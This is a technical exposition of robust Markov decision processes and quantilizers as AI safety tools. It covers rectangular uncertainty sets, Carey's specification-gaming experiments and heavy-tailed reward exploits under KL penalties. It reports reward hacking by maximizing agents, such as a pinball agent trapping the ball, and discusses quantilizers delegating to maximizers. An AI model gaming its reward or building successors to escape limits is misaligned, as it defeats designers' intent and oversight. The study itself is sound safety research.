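The return $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected total reward of an agent that follows $\pi$ when the true kernel is $P$. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that depends on the state $s$, the action $a$ and the next state $s'$ is written $r(s,a,s')$. In the basic model, the adversary picks one kernel before the process starts and cannot change it, while the agent may react to what it sees. Jay Satia and Roy Lave studied such problems in 1973. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to solve an important class of them efficiently.

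### The robust Bellman equation

Listing every policy and every kernel is hopeless, so the standard method works backwards from the value of each state. In an ordinary MDP with a known kernel, the value $v(s)$ of a state is the best the agent can expect from there on, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$v(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

The robust version adds a minimum over kernels and lets the agent randomize, with $\pi(a\mid s)$ as the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

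$$v(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

A program can solve this by *value iteration*. It starts from any guess at the values, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.9$ the error falls below 1 percent of its starting size within 44 rounds.

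### Two gates

Whether the solution matches the designer's intent depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Suppose a path crosses gate A and then gate B. A warden stands at A for a share $p$ of the time and at B for the rest, propping open whichever gate they are at. Gate A is therefore open with probability $p$ and gate B with probability $1-p$. Assume the warden moves around enough for the two crossings to be independent once $p$ is fixed. The designer knows only that $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. The reward is 1 for getting through both gates and 0 if a closed gate ends the trip, with no discounting.

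The chance of getting through is $p(1-p)$. It is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and falls to 0.16 at either end of the range, so the worst case is 0.16.

The robust Bellman equation gives a different answer. At gate B the worst value of $1-p$ is 0.2, which occurs at $p=0.8$, so $v(B)=0.2$. At gate A the worst value of $p\,v(B)$ is $0.2\times0.2$, which occurs at $p=0.2$, so $v(A)=0.04$. If an agent can take a sure 0.1 instead of making the trip, it makes the trip under the first calculation and takes the 0.1 under the second.

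The discrepancy arises because the equation has a separate minimum for each state. The adversary picks the worst row of the kernel for gate A and the worst row for gate B, and the solution is the value of the kernel that joins them. If the plausible set contains that joined kernel, this value is the true worst case. Here the set doesn't contain it, because $p$ can't be both 0.2 and 0.8. A set that always contains the joined kernel is called *rectangular*, after the rectangle of points obtained by letting two coordinates vary independently.

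Value iteration runs without error even when the set isn't rectangular. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the November 2026 introduction to the field, proves that the robust Bellman equation has exactly one solution for any compact (closed and bounded) set, rectangular or not. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that when the set isn't rectangular, the equation computes the worst case over the smallest rectangular set containing it. A designer can therefore specify a set in which the gates are linked, run value iteration, and get an agent that treats them as unlinked.

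If the story about the warden is right, crossing is worth at least 0.16, and the agent that takes the sure 0.1 loses at least 0.06. The two worst cases differ by a larger factor on longer paths. With three such pairs of gates in a row and the same $p$ throughout, the shared worst case is about 0.0041 and the rectangular one is 0.000064, 64 times smaller. The same problem arises in larger problems with many estimates. If 20 estimates each have an independent 5 percent chance of being badly wrong in the harmful direction, the probability that all 20 are is about $10^{-26}$, yet a rectangular set includes that combination among the plausible ones.

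But the link between the gates is also an assumption. If different wardens look after the two gates and each gate is open 30 percent of the time, crossing is worth only 0.09. The agent that trusted its floor of 0.16 would have done better to take the sure 0.1.

### State-action and state rectangularity

The sets that Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, studied are *state-action rectangular*, usually written sa-rectangular. The adversary chooses the distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ for each state and action from its own set $\mathcal{C}_{sa}$, whatever it chooses elsewhere. The robust Bellman equation then simplifies to

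$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{q\in\mathcal{C}_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

The program finds the worst distribution for each action and takes the action with the best worst-case result. The agent never needs to randomize, and the sets $\mathcal{C}_{sa}$ need not be convex. A designer can build each set by putting a small ball around the estimated distribution, with a radius that may depend on how often that action has been tried.

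In a *state-rectangular* (s-rectangular) set, the adversary chooses independently for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem worked out the theory of these sets in 2013.

The difference shows when the two gates are side by side and the agent can try only one. Either gate alone has a worst case of 0.2. Suppose the agent chooses by tossing a fair coin. In the state-rectangular set, one $p$ governs both gates, so the chance of getting through is $0.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5$ whatever $p$ is. In the state-action rectangular set, the adversary can set both chances to 0.2, so the worst case is still 0.2 with the coin. The calculation is the same as for a coin toss between two bets on Ellsberg's unknown urn.

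State-rectangular sets can thus be less pessimistic, but the agent may have to randomize to benefit. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that randomizing can be hard to justify to practitioners, for example in medicine, because a random number generator then makes part of the decision. The probabilities can also be awkward. In one of the paper's examples, with two states and two actions, the best policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.732.

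If the set is compact, convex and state-rectangular, it contains a single kernel $P^*$ such that the robust policy is also an optimal policy for an expected-value agent who is certain of $P^*$. $P^*$ is the counterpart of Wald's least favorable prior. For the side-by-side gates, $P^*$ has $p=0.5$. An expected-value agent who believed this would be indifferent between the gates and might always use the same one, so believing $P^*$ isn't enough to make an agent robust.

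### Why the agent doesn't explore

For the same sets, there is always an optimal policy that is *stationary*, meaning that it depends only on the present state. Such a policy is easy to store and run. Its optimality also means that the agent gains nothing from learning while it acts.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example of how this happens. Adapted to the gates, the agent returns to the side-by-side pair every second step, and one gate is always open while the other is always shut. The plausible set contains two kernels, $p=0$ and $p=1$. An agent that tosses a coin to choose a gate on its first visit, learns which one is open, and uses that gate from then on guarantees a discounted total of 4.29 at $\gamma=0.9$. The best stationary policy tosses the coin on every visit and guarantees only 2.37.

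Adding every $p$ between 0 and 1 makes the set convex. The adversary can then pick $p=0.5$, under which each gate is open on a random half of the visits and the agent learns nothing useful from past visits. The best guarantee drops to 2.37.

For a single decision, adding mixtures to a plausible set never lowers the worst case of an action. The same holds here for a mixture in which one coin toss at the outset decides which gate is permanently open. But averaging the two kernels gives a world in which a new coin toss decides this on every visit. By filling in the set with such averages, the designer adds a scenario in which exploration is pointless, and the agent plans for it. The agent will use new evidence only if somebody estimates the set again and recomputes the policy.

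### What becomes hard without rectangularity

With a state-rectangular set, finding the worst case for a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP, so fast standard algorithms apply. In this MDP, the adversary makes the decisions, its actions in each state are the plausible rows for that state, and its rewards are the agent's losses.

This calculation can be NP-hard for a general set, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The proof in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses a traveler who moves among $n$ cities without making any choices, earning 1 on every visit to the home city and nothing elsewhere. The plausible set contains every kernel that uses only existing roads and in which the probabilities of entering each city, added up over the cities of departure, sum to 1, a condition that links the kernel's rows.

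The adversary minimizes the return by keeping the traveler away from home for as long as possible. Under the condition on the columns, the average time between visits home can't exceed $n$ steps, so the return can't fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The worst-case return equals this bound exactly when some round trip visits every city once. Computing the worst-case return would therefore settle whether such a trip exists, which is a famously hard problem.

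With general sets, there is also no guarantee that any stationary policy is optimal. The agent may need to base its decisions on its entire history, which takes more memory as time passes.

### Consistency over time

Besides efficient computation, another argument for rectangular sets is dynamic consistency, the requirement that an agent should not later want to depart from a plan it judged best at the start. In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider derived rectangular sets from axioms that include this requirement. Their maximin agent holds a set of priors over sequences of events and updates each prior by Bayes' rule as events unfold. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, trace state rectangularity to Epstein and Schneider's paper.

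The gates one behind the other show what can go wrong. Suppose there is a hut between them where the agent can stop for a sure 0.3, and the agent can still take a sure 0.1 instead of setting out. With one shared $p$, its plans have these worst cases at the start:

| Plan | Value for a given $p$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Take the sure payment | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cross A, stop at the hut | $0.3p$ | 0.06 |
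| Cross A, go on through B | $p(1-p)$ | 0.16 |

The agent sets out intending to cross both gates. After gate A, continuing has a worst case of 0.2, because $p$ could be 0.8. Stopping at the hut gives 0.3, so the agent stops there. It has turned down a guaranteed 0.1 and ended up crossing gate A and stopping at the hut, a plan with a worst case of 0.06.

The worst case of the whole trip was as high as 0.16 because a low $p$ is bad at gate A but good at gate B. After the first gate, a high $p$ can only hurt the agent. An agent that foresaw its change of mind would take the 0.1 at the start, but by its own standard it would be better off if somebody locked the hut.

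An agent with the rectangular set has no such conflict. It values gate B at 0.3, because it would stop at the hut, and gate A at $0.2\times0.3=0.06$, so it takes the 0.1. It avoids the conflict by valuing the trip at less than it could be worth in any scenario with a single $p$. A designer who believes in the shared $p$ can instead make the agent commit to its original plan, provided the commitment still holds when the agent reaches the hut.

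A policy is uniformly optimal if it is best for every probability distribution over starting states. A theorem in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for MDPs with at least two states and two actions, a compact convex uncertainty set guarantees such a policy for every choice of rewards and discount factor exactly when the set is state-rectangular.

Rectangular sets are also useful when the world may change. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that for a compact, convex, state-rectangular set, a stationary policy has the same worst case whether the adversary must keep one kernel or may switch to another in the set at every step. The guarantee therefore still holds if the dynamics change over time but stay within the set. If the warden's habits could change while the agent is walking from A to B, 0.04 is the right worst case after all.

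### Linking states through shared factors

Many designers want something between one shared parameter and complete independence. In a *factor-rectangular*, or r-rectangular, set, every row of the kernel is a mixture of the same $r$ distributions over next states, called factors:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{sa}\,w_i.$$

The weights $u^i_{sa}$ are fixed, and the adversary chooses each factor $w_i$ from its own set. Suppose a quiet street and a busy street can each lead to a delivery or a crash. The quiet street puts weight 0.9 on a fair-weather factor and 0.1 on a foul-weather one, while the busy street puts 0.5 on each. If the adversary raises the probability of a crash in foul weather, it raises the risk on both streets.

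The two consecutive gates don't fit this form. A factor is a distribution over next states. Gate A, when open, leads to gate B, and gate B, when open, leads to the far side. Any factor with weight in both gates' rows can therefore lead only to a closed gate, so the gates cannot share $p$.

Goyal and Grand-Clement gave the first efficient algorithm for finding the best policy with a factor-rectangular set, and tested it on a standard machine-maintenance problem. The machine has eight stages of wear and two repair states, and at each step the operator either repairs it or does nothing. The machine earns 20 per step in the first seven stages, 0 in the eighth, 18 in the normal repair state and 10 in the long one. The discount factor is 0.8, and all ten starting states are equally likely.

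They built two plausible sets around the same nominal kernel. For the factor set they approximated the kernel with 12 factors and let each entry of a factor move by up to $\tau$, with total movement of at most $\sqrt{10}\,\tau$ per factor. For the state-rectangular set they let each transition probability move by up to $\tau$, with total movement of at most $\sqrt{20}\,\tau$ per state across both actions. The figures below are scaled so that the nominal kernel's best policy earns 100 under that kernel.

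| | $\tau=0.05$ | $\tau=0.07$ | $\tau=0.09$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy, worst case in the factor set | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 |
| Nominal policy, worst case in the state set | 91.74 | 88.56 | 85.46 |
| Robust policy for the state set, worst case in that set | 91.90 | 89.09 | 86.62 |
| Robust policy for the state set, under the nominal kernel | 99.28 | 98.53 | 97.81 |

In this problem, the robust policy for the factor set was identical to the nominal policy at every $\tau$. The robust policy for the state set differed from the nominal policy and was randomized. At $\tau=0.09$, it raised worst-case performance by 1.16 points and lowered performance under the nominal kernel by 2.19 points.

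Goyal and Grand-Clement take the results as a sign that factor sets are less conservative. They also report that the factor policy did better on randomly drawn kernels, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they drew the kernels from around the nominal kernel, and the factor policy was the same as the nominal policy.

### Which sets allow dynamic programming

*Dynamic programming* means solving a problem through an equation like Bellman's. Grand-Clément and colleagues determined which plausible sets permit it, in the sense that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct worst case of every stationary policy for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors. Among compact convex sets, only the state-rectangular ones qualify, and these include the state-action rectangular ones.

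Their proof relies on a condition they call *simultaneous solvability*. A set of kernels satisfies it if, for every assignment of one linear objective to each state, a single kernel in the set minimizes all the objectives at once. The linked gates violate the condition because gate A's objective is lowest at $p=0.2$ and gate B's at $p=0.8$.

Factor-rectangular sets also fail in general. Suppose two states each have a single action and share the same uncertain transition row, which leads to X with probability $q$ and to Y otherwise, with $q$ between 0.2 and 0.8. One state gives a reward of 1 for landing in X, and the other gives a reward of 1 for landing in Y. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, its expected reward from the first step is $0.5q+0.5(1-q)=0.5$ for every $q$. The Bellman equation gives 0.2 because it minimizes over $q$ separately for each state.

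Factor sets do work if rewards don't depend on the next state. The row then matters only through the value of the states it leads to, so the worst choice of a factor is the one that leads to the least valuable states. That choice is the same for every state that uses the factor, so a single kernel is worst for all states.

But that agreement also means that the link between them, which was supposed to make the agent less pessimistic, has no effect on the worst case of any stationary policy. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that in this case the worst case over a factor set equals the worst case over the smallest state-action rectangular set that contains it.

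The rewards in the machine experiment don't depend on the next state, so the factor set's better figures cannot come from linking the states. They must come from differences in the size and shape of the two sets, which Goyal and Grand-Clement built separately. One difference is in the budgets. The nominal policy uses one action in each state, and in the state set the adversary can use its entire budget of $\sqrt{20}\,\tau$ on that action's row. In the factor set no row can move by more than $\sqrt{10}\,\tau$ in total, which is smaller by a factor of 1.41. The nominal policy's losses in the state set are between 1.46 and 1.48 times its losses in the factor set, so the budgets may account for most of the gap.

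Dynamic programming therefore doesn't work for a set that benefits from linking its states. Grand-Clément and colleagues recommend looking for such sets that a computer can still handle, and cite two papers from 2025 that work without dynamic programming. Navdeep Kumar and colleagues study sets with a single limit on the total error across the whole kernel. Mengmeng Li, Daniel Kuhn and Tobias Sutter build a non-rectangular set from recorded behavior and search for a good policy by gradual improvement.

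In the gate example, a single budget for both errors makes the worst case less pessimistic. Suppose each gate is open with an estimated probability of 0.5, and each estimate could be too high by up to 0.3. If both errors can reach their limits, the worst-case probability that both gates are open is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. If the two errors can add up to at most 0.3, the adversary does best to use the whole budget on one gate, and the worst case is $0.2\times0.5=0.10$. Each way of dividing the budget between the gates defines a small rectangular set, and the whole plausible set is the union of these. An algorithm can use this structure, although it still has to search over the divisions.

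### Knowing what happens after a failure

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a pessimistic Bayesian agent in 2020, object to robust MDPs for a different reason. They argue that these models require the designer to know roughly what the transition probabilities are everywhere, including in the failure states the agent is supposed to avoid. This is true of a nominal kernel with a modest radius around each row. The obvious way to learn what a robot does after skidding on ice is to let it skid, but nobody can collect that data when a single failure is unacceptable.

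A designer can answer part of the objection within the framework by making a failure state *absorbing*, meaning that the agent never leaves it, and giving it a very low value. The designer then doesn't have to model what follows a failure, but still has to specify limits on how likely each action is to cause one.

When there is no data even for that, the designer can let the row be any distribution over next states. Suppose the delivery robot can take a familiar footpath worth 1.9 or an untested bridge. With an unrestricted row, the bridge is worth only as much as the worst state it could lead to. If the list of states includes "in the river", worth −100, the robot avoids the bridge even though nobody has estimated the chance of falling in.

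This works only if the list of outcomes includes the river. If the worst listed outcome of taking the bridge is a late delivery worth 2, the robot crosses with an apparent guarantee of 2. Even if the designer widens the rows, they contain only distributions over states that somebody thought of and assigned values to.

Unrestricted rows also leave the agent with little to plan for. If every row is unrestricted and the reward depends only on the present state and action, the robust Bellman equation becomes

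$$v(s)=\max_a r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'}v(s').$$

The last term is the same for every action, so the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If the reward depends only on the state, all actions have the same value. Because these sets are convex and rectangular, they give the agent no reason to explore, so the designer has to narrow some rows using data from elsewhere to get sensible behavior.

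## Hidden costs near trusted behavior: quantilizers

A robust MDP includes only the payoffs that somebody listed. A *quantilizer* is an agent for designers who expect that list to be incomplete. The designer can score actions with a utility function $U$, but suspects that $U$ leaves out some kind of harm and can't say which. The designer also has examples of behavior, usually human, that rarely does serious harm. The quantilizer uses $U$ to choose among actions like those in the examples.

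Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 paper she wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research nonprofit. MIRI's 2015 announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

The trusted behavior enters as a *base distribution* $D$, which gives a probability to each action. A $q$-quantilizer, with $q$ between 0 and 1, ranks the actions by $U$, keeps the best ones until their total probability under $D$ reaches $q$, and picks one of these at random in proportion to $D$. Each action above the cutoff then has probability

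$$Q_q(a)=\frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Actions below the cutoff have probability zero, and an action exactly at the cutoff gets the remaining probability. A 0.1-quantilizer with a human base distribution picks at random from the best tenth of what people would do. At $q=1$ the agent imitates $D$, and as $q$ approaches 0 it always takes the highest-scoring action that has positive probability under $D$.

### The largest hidden cost

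A quantilizer is a maximin agent whose scenarios are hidden cost functions. Each function $c$ assigns every action a cost $c(a)\ge 0$ that $U$ omits, so the action is really worth $U(a)-c(a)$. The plausible set contains every such function that satisfies one condition:

$$\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)\le k.$$

The condition is that trusted behavior has an expected hidden cost of at most $k$. The reasoning is that people may forget to write "don't crash the market" into the utility function, but they seldom crash the market. The condition limits only the expected cost, so an action that people rarely take can still have an enormous hidden cost.

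Suppose the agent follows a strategy $S$, which takes action $a$ with probability $S(a)$. Its expected hidden cost is

$$\sum_a S(a)c(a)=\sum_a\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}\,D(a)c(a)\;\le\;k\,\max_a\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}.$$

The adversary can reach this bound by finding the action $a^*$ with the largest ratio, giving it a cost of $k/D(a^*)$, and making every other action free. If $S$ ever takes an action that $D$ never takes, the cost has no limit. The maximin problem is therefore

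$$\max_S\left\{\mathbb{E}_S[U]-k\max_a\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}\right\}.$$

If the largest ratio is fixed at $1/q$, no action's probability can exceed $D(a)/q$. The agent then gets the highest average score by giving the best action as much probability as this limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This is the quantilizer, and choosing the best $q$ solves the whole problem. The agent has to randomize because the adversary knows its probabilities but not which action it will draw.

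### A hundred actions

Let there be 100 actions that $D$ takes equally often, with scores from 1 to 100. The average score of the top fraction $q$ is $100.5-50q$ when $q$ is a whole number of hundredths, so the guarantee is

$$100.5-50q-\frac{k}{q}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q=\sqrt{k/50}$, which the table rounds to the best whole hundredth.

| $k$ | Best $q$ | Average score | Largest hidden cost | Guarantee |
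|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 93.5 | 7.1 | 86.4 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 78 | 22.2 | 55.8 |
| 50 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 | 0.5 |

The agent purely maximizes at $k=0.005$ and purely imitates at $k=50$. When $k$ is above 50.5, no strategy guarantees a positive payoff, so the agent does nothing if that option is available and has a payoff of 0. At $k=1$, maximizing guarantees 0 and imitating guarantees 49.5, both well below the quantilizer's guarantee.

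Underestimating $k$ lowers the guarantee more than overestimating it does. A designer who assumes 0.005 when the true value is 1 sets $q$ to 0.01 and gets a real guarantee of 0 instead of 86.4. Assuming 1 when the true value is 0.005 gives a guarantee of about 93.5 instead of 99.5.

No value of $k$ is given, so the designer has to choose one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilizing agents whose reward signal may be faulty, leaves open how such an agent could set its own threshold. *MONA* (2025) proposes a different defense against reward hacking, which is when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer did not want. It describes a similar problem with regularization, the general practice of holding an agent near some reference behavior, because the right strength is hard to judge when the overseer can't detect the hacking.

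### If hidden rewards can be positive

The derivation assumed that whatever $U$ omits is bad. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this assumption. In its *robust reward problem*, the true payoff is $U(a)+I(a)$, where $I$ is a hidden reward that can be positive or negative and whose average under $D$ is at least $-k$. The paper then varies only the range of values that $I$ may take.

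Suppose first that $I$ has a ceiling $b$. The shortfall $b-I(a)$ is never negative and averages at most $k+b$ under $D$, so this is the original problem with a bigger budget. The quantilizer still has the best guarantee, now

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U]+b-\frac{k+b}{q}.$$

In the example with $k=1$, a ceiling of 10 on each action's hidden benefit raises the best $q$ from 0.14 to 0.47 and lowers the guarantee from 86.4 to 63.6. Once the ceiling reaches 49, the best $q$ is 1. Possible hidden benefits make the agent more timid because the adversary can use them to offset a larger penalty on another action. For example, it can give 99 actions a bonus of 10 each and the last one a penalty of 1,090, and the average under $D$ is still $-1$.

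If $I$ has a floor but no ceiling, quantilizing is no longer the best choice. The adversary can put a huge bonus on an action the quantilizer discarded, offsetting the worst allowed penalty on every action it kept. The quantilizer may then suffer the full penalty whichever action it draws, so it might as well take the top-scoring one. With a floor of $-10$, the optimizer guarantees $100-10=90$, the 0.14-quantilizer 83.5 and the imitator 49.5. With a floor of $-80$, the optimizer guarantees only 20, and imitation is best.

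If $I$ has neither limit, only imitating $D$ guarantees anything. Any other strategy takes some action more often than $D$ does and some action less often. The adversary can penalize the first action and give the second a matching bonus, which keeps the average under $D$ the same, and then increase both without limit.

So the same utility function, demonstrations and $k$ can favor quantilizing, optimizing or imitating, depending on what hidden rewards the designer allows. A ceiling on hidden benefits is hard to defend for an agent with broad effects on the world. MIRI concedes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If large hidden benefits and harms normally cancel out in human behavior, selecting by $U$ can keep the harms and lose the benefits. The ceiling is easier to accept for a narrow task, where an action can do serious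 harm in many ways that $U$ leaves out but can hardly do much better than its score.

### Three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy reward. In the first, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line quickly, but its proxy reward is how far right it is. In the second, a one-legged robot should hop forward without falling, but the proxy is how far it leans forward. In the third, the agent plays pinball for points, and the hidden cost is a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely.

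People provided 901 demonstration runs for the car, 3,835 for the hopper and 380 for pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by proxy reward, kept the top fraction $q$, and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey tried values of $q$ from 0.5 down to 0.01, and compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the runs and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

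The maximizers gamed all three tasks. The car sat on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers on all three.

The results were weaker against imitation. In the hopper task, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, while quantilizers with larger $q$ improved little. In the car and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, which is more favorable than what its results section reports.

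Pinball was also the only task that met the condition for a quantilizer guarantee, since its hidden reward is never positive. But the theorems concern the exact distribution $Q_q$, and Carey points out that the agents only approximated it using samples from $D$. The top hundredth of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to train a network on. The hopper had ten times as many runs, and among the human runs, forward lean correlated with good hopping. Quantilizing by a proxy helps only if the proxy still picks out the better part of the trusted behavior.

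### Rare actions and repeated choices

A quantilizer can multiply the probability of a harmful action by as much as $1/q$. It reaches that limit when the harmful action scores well, which is the case people worry about. Suppose a disastrous action has probability 0.001 under $D$ and also has the highest score. A 0.1-quantilizer takes it 1 percent of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer 10 percent of the time and a 0.001-quantilizer always. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the low-risk case to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. It calls quantilization risky because the designer can keep lowering $q$, which seems to keep improving performance as the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden.

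When the agent makes many choices, the factors by which hidden costs grow can multiply. Suppose it names two numbers between 0 and 1, the payoff is their sum, the base distribution $D$ is uniform, and $q$ is one eighth. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately, both numbers are always above 0.875. Such pairs have probability 1/64 under $D$, so a hidden cost that falls on exactly those pairs is, on average, 64 times as large as under $D$. If the agent instead quantilizes over pairs, it draws from all pairs that sum to at least 1.5. This reduces the factor to 8 but also lowers the average payoff from 1.875 to 1.667.

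Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the cap intact but quickly becomes impractical as plans get longer. The alternative is to assume that hidden costs add up over the choices, in which case quantilizing each choice separately raises the total by at most a factor of $1/q$. Taylor describes how this assumption could fail. A trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share, and the base distribution $D$ is a coin toss, so no single decision is more than twice as likely as under $D$. Another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. The sequence that spells out a dangerous program could be $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times as likely as under the coin toss, while adding up the costs minute by minute would give a factor of 2.

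Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, worked out a version for MDPs with known dynamics. The hidden cost is a penalty attached to states, and its average under a trusted policy $\sigma$ is at most $\eta$. Write $Z_\pi(s)$ for the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The agent then solves

$$\max_\pi\left\{\mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R]-\eta\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}\right\}.$$

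If the trusted policy spends 10 percent of its time in a server room and the new policy spends 40 percent, the hidden cost may be up to four times as large as under the trusted policy. Kosoy proved that with ordinary discounting some stationary policy is optimal, though it may have to randomize, and that it can be found in polynomial time. The budget $\eta$ links the penalties of all the states, so this plausible set isn't rectangular, but the problem stays manageable because only the rewards are uncertain.

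How much protection this gives depends on what counts as a state. If the state in the trading example includes the recorded file, $\sigma$ almost never reaches a state with the dangerous file, so the ratio is enormous. If the state is only the current share price, the penalty misses the problem.

### A maximizer with a short instruction

One objection to quantilizers is that over a rich enough set of strategies they are maximizers in another form. Suppose $D$ generates random computer programs, so that a particular program of $n$ bits has probability of about $2^{-n}$. The best program of that length then makes up at least a $2^{-n}$ share of $D$, so a quantilizer with $q=2^{-n}$ scores at least as well as that program. Conversely, a fixed pseudorandom list of strategies will include one from the top $2^{-n}$ within its first few multiples of $2^n$ entries, and specifying its position takes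 only about $n$ bits. So quantilizing at one in a billion is roughly as powerful as maximizing over strategies that fit into 30 bits plus some fixed overhead.

The argument is sound, but it relies on a base distribution of random programs, and a designer has no reason to trust that these have a low expected hidden cost. Without a small $k$, the ratio cap guarantees very little. If $D$ instead describes what careful people do, a short instruction can only single out something that careful people sometimes do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies whether various decision rules, including quantilizers, tend to seek power. One special case it considers is a uniform base distribution over outcomes, which carries no information about what is safe.

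A related worry is that the agent could build a maximizer and delegate the task to it. MIRI replies that this is a good way to reach a fixed target score but not necessarily to quantilize, because such delegation may be very unlikely under the base distribution. If people would do it once in a billion times, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in ten million. The reply is weaker for an agent that imitates programmers, who write and run optimization software every day. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it modifies itself or builds new agents, so the cap on how often it delegates may not carry over to its successors.

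### Ratio caps and KL penalties

Developers of language models already keep their systems near a trusted distribution, but usually with a different measure. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer trains a model to maximize a reward learned from people's judgments, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the KL divergence was still the most popular penalty in 2026. Unlike a KL ball over outcomes, which limits the adversary, this penalty limits the agent.

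The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(S\|D)$ is the average of $\ln\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}$ over the agent's own actions, so a huge ratio on an action the agent rarely takes barely affects it. The duality formula for KL balls, with $\mathrm{KL}(S\|D)$ as the radius, also bounds the expected hidden cost. A KL penalty therefore gives a guarantee if the designer can bound the formula's second term, $\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_D[e^{c/\lambda}]$, for some $\lambda$. This requires large hidden costs to be exponentially rare under $D$. If their probability falls more slowly than any exponential (a *heavy-tailed* distribution), the term is infinite for every $\lambda$ and the bound is useless.

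Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the failure is real and not just a weakness of the bound. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, such a policy may be no more useful than the reference model.

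The construction raises the probability of scores above a high threshold $t$ to a multiple of $1/t$. Suppose the reference model's score exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t\ge 1$, so its average score is 1.5. The table shows the effect of a policy that raises this probability to $10/t$.

| $t$ | Probability before | Probability after | New average score | KL divergence | Largest ratio |
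|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.01 | 16.5 | 0.15 | $10^7$ |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.00001 | 16.5 | 0.0003 | $10^{13}$ |

The average is eleven times the original in both rows, and the KL divergence shrinks as the exploit becomes more extreme. A 0.01-quantilizer can't do this, because its largest ratio is 100. Its highest possible average is about 7, the average of the top hundredth of the reference model's outputs.

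However, the cap doesn't ensure that a high score reflects high true utility. Kwa and colleagues also examined an agent that samples from the reference distribution, conditional on the score exceeding a threshold. A quantilizer does the same, with a threshold that rises as $q$ shrinks. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's average true utility falls back to the reference model's as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the agent's average true utility instead grows without bound. So when errors are heavy-tailed, a very small $q$ adds risk with almost no benefit.

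Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-reward sequence 1 percent of the time would have gained only about 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. For those models, the KL penalty outweighed the gain from that exploit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replaced KL with the *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha$:

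$$\mathcal{D}_\alpha(S\|D)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_a S(a)\left(\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

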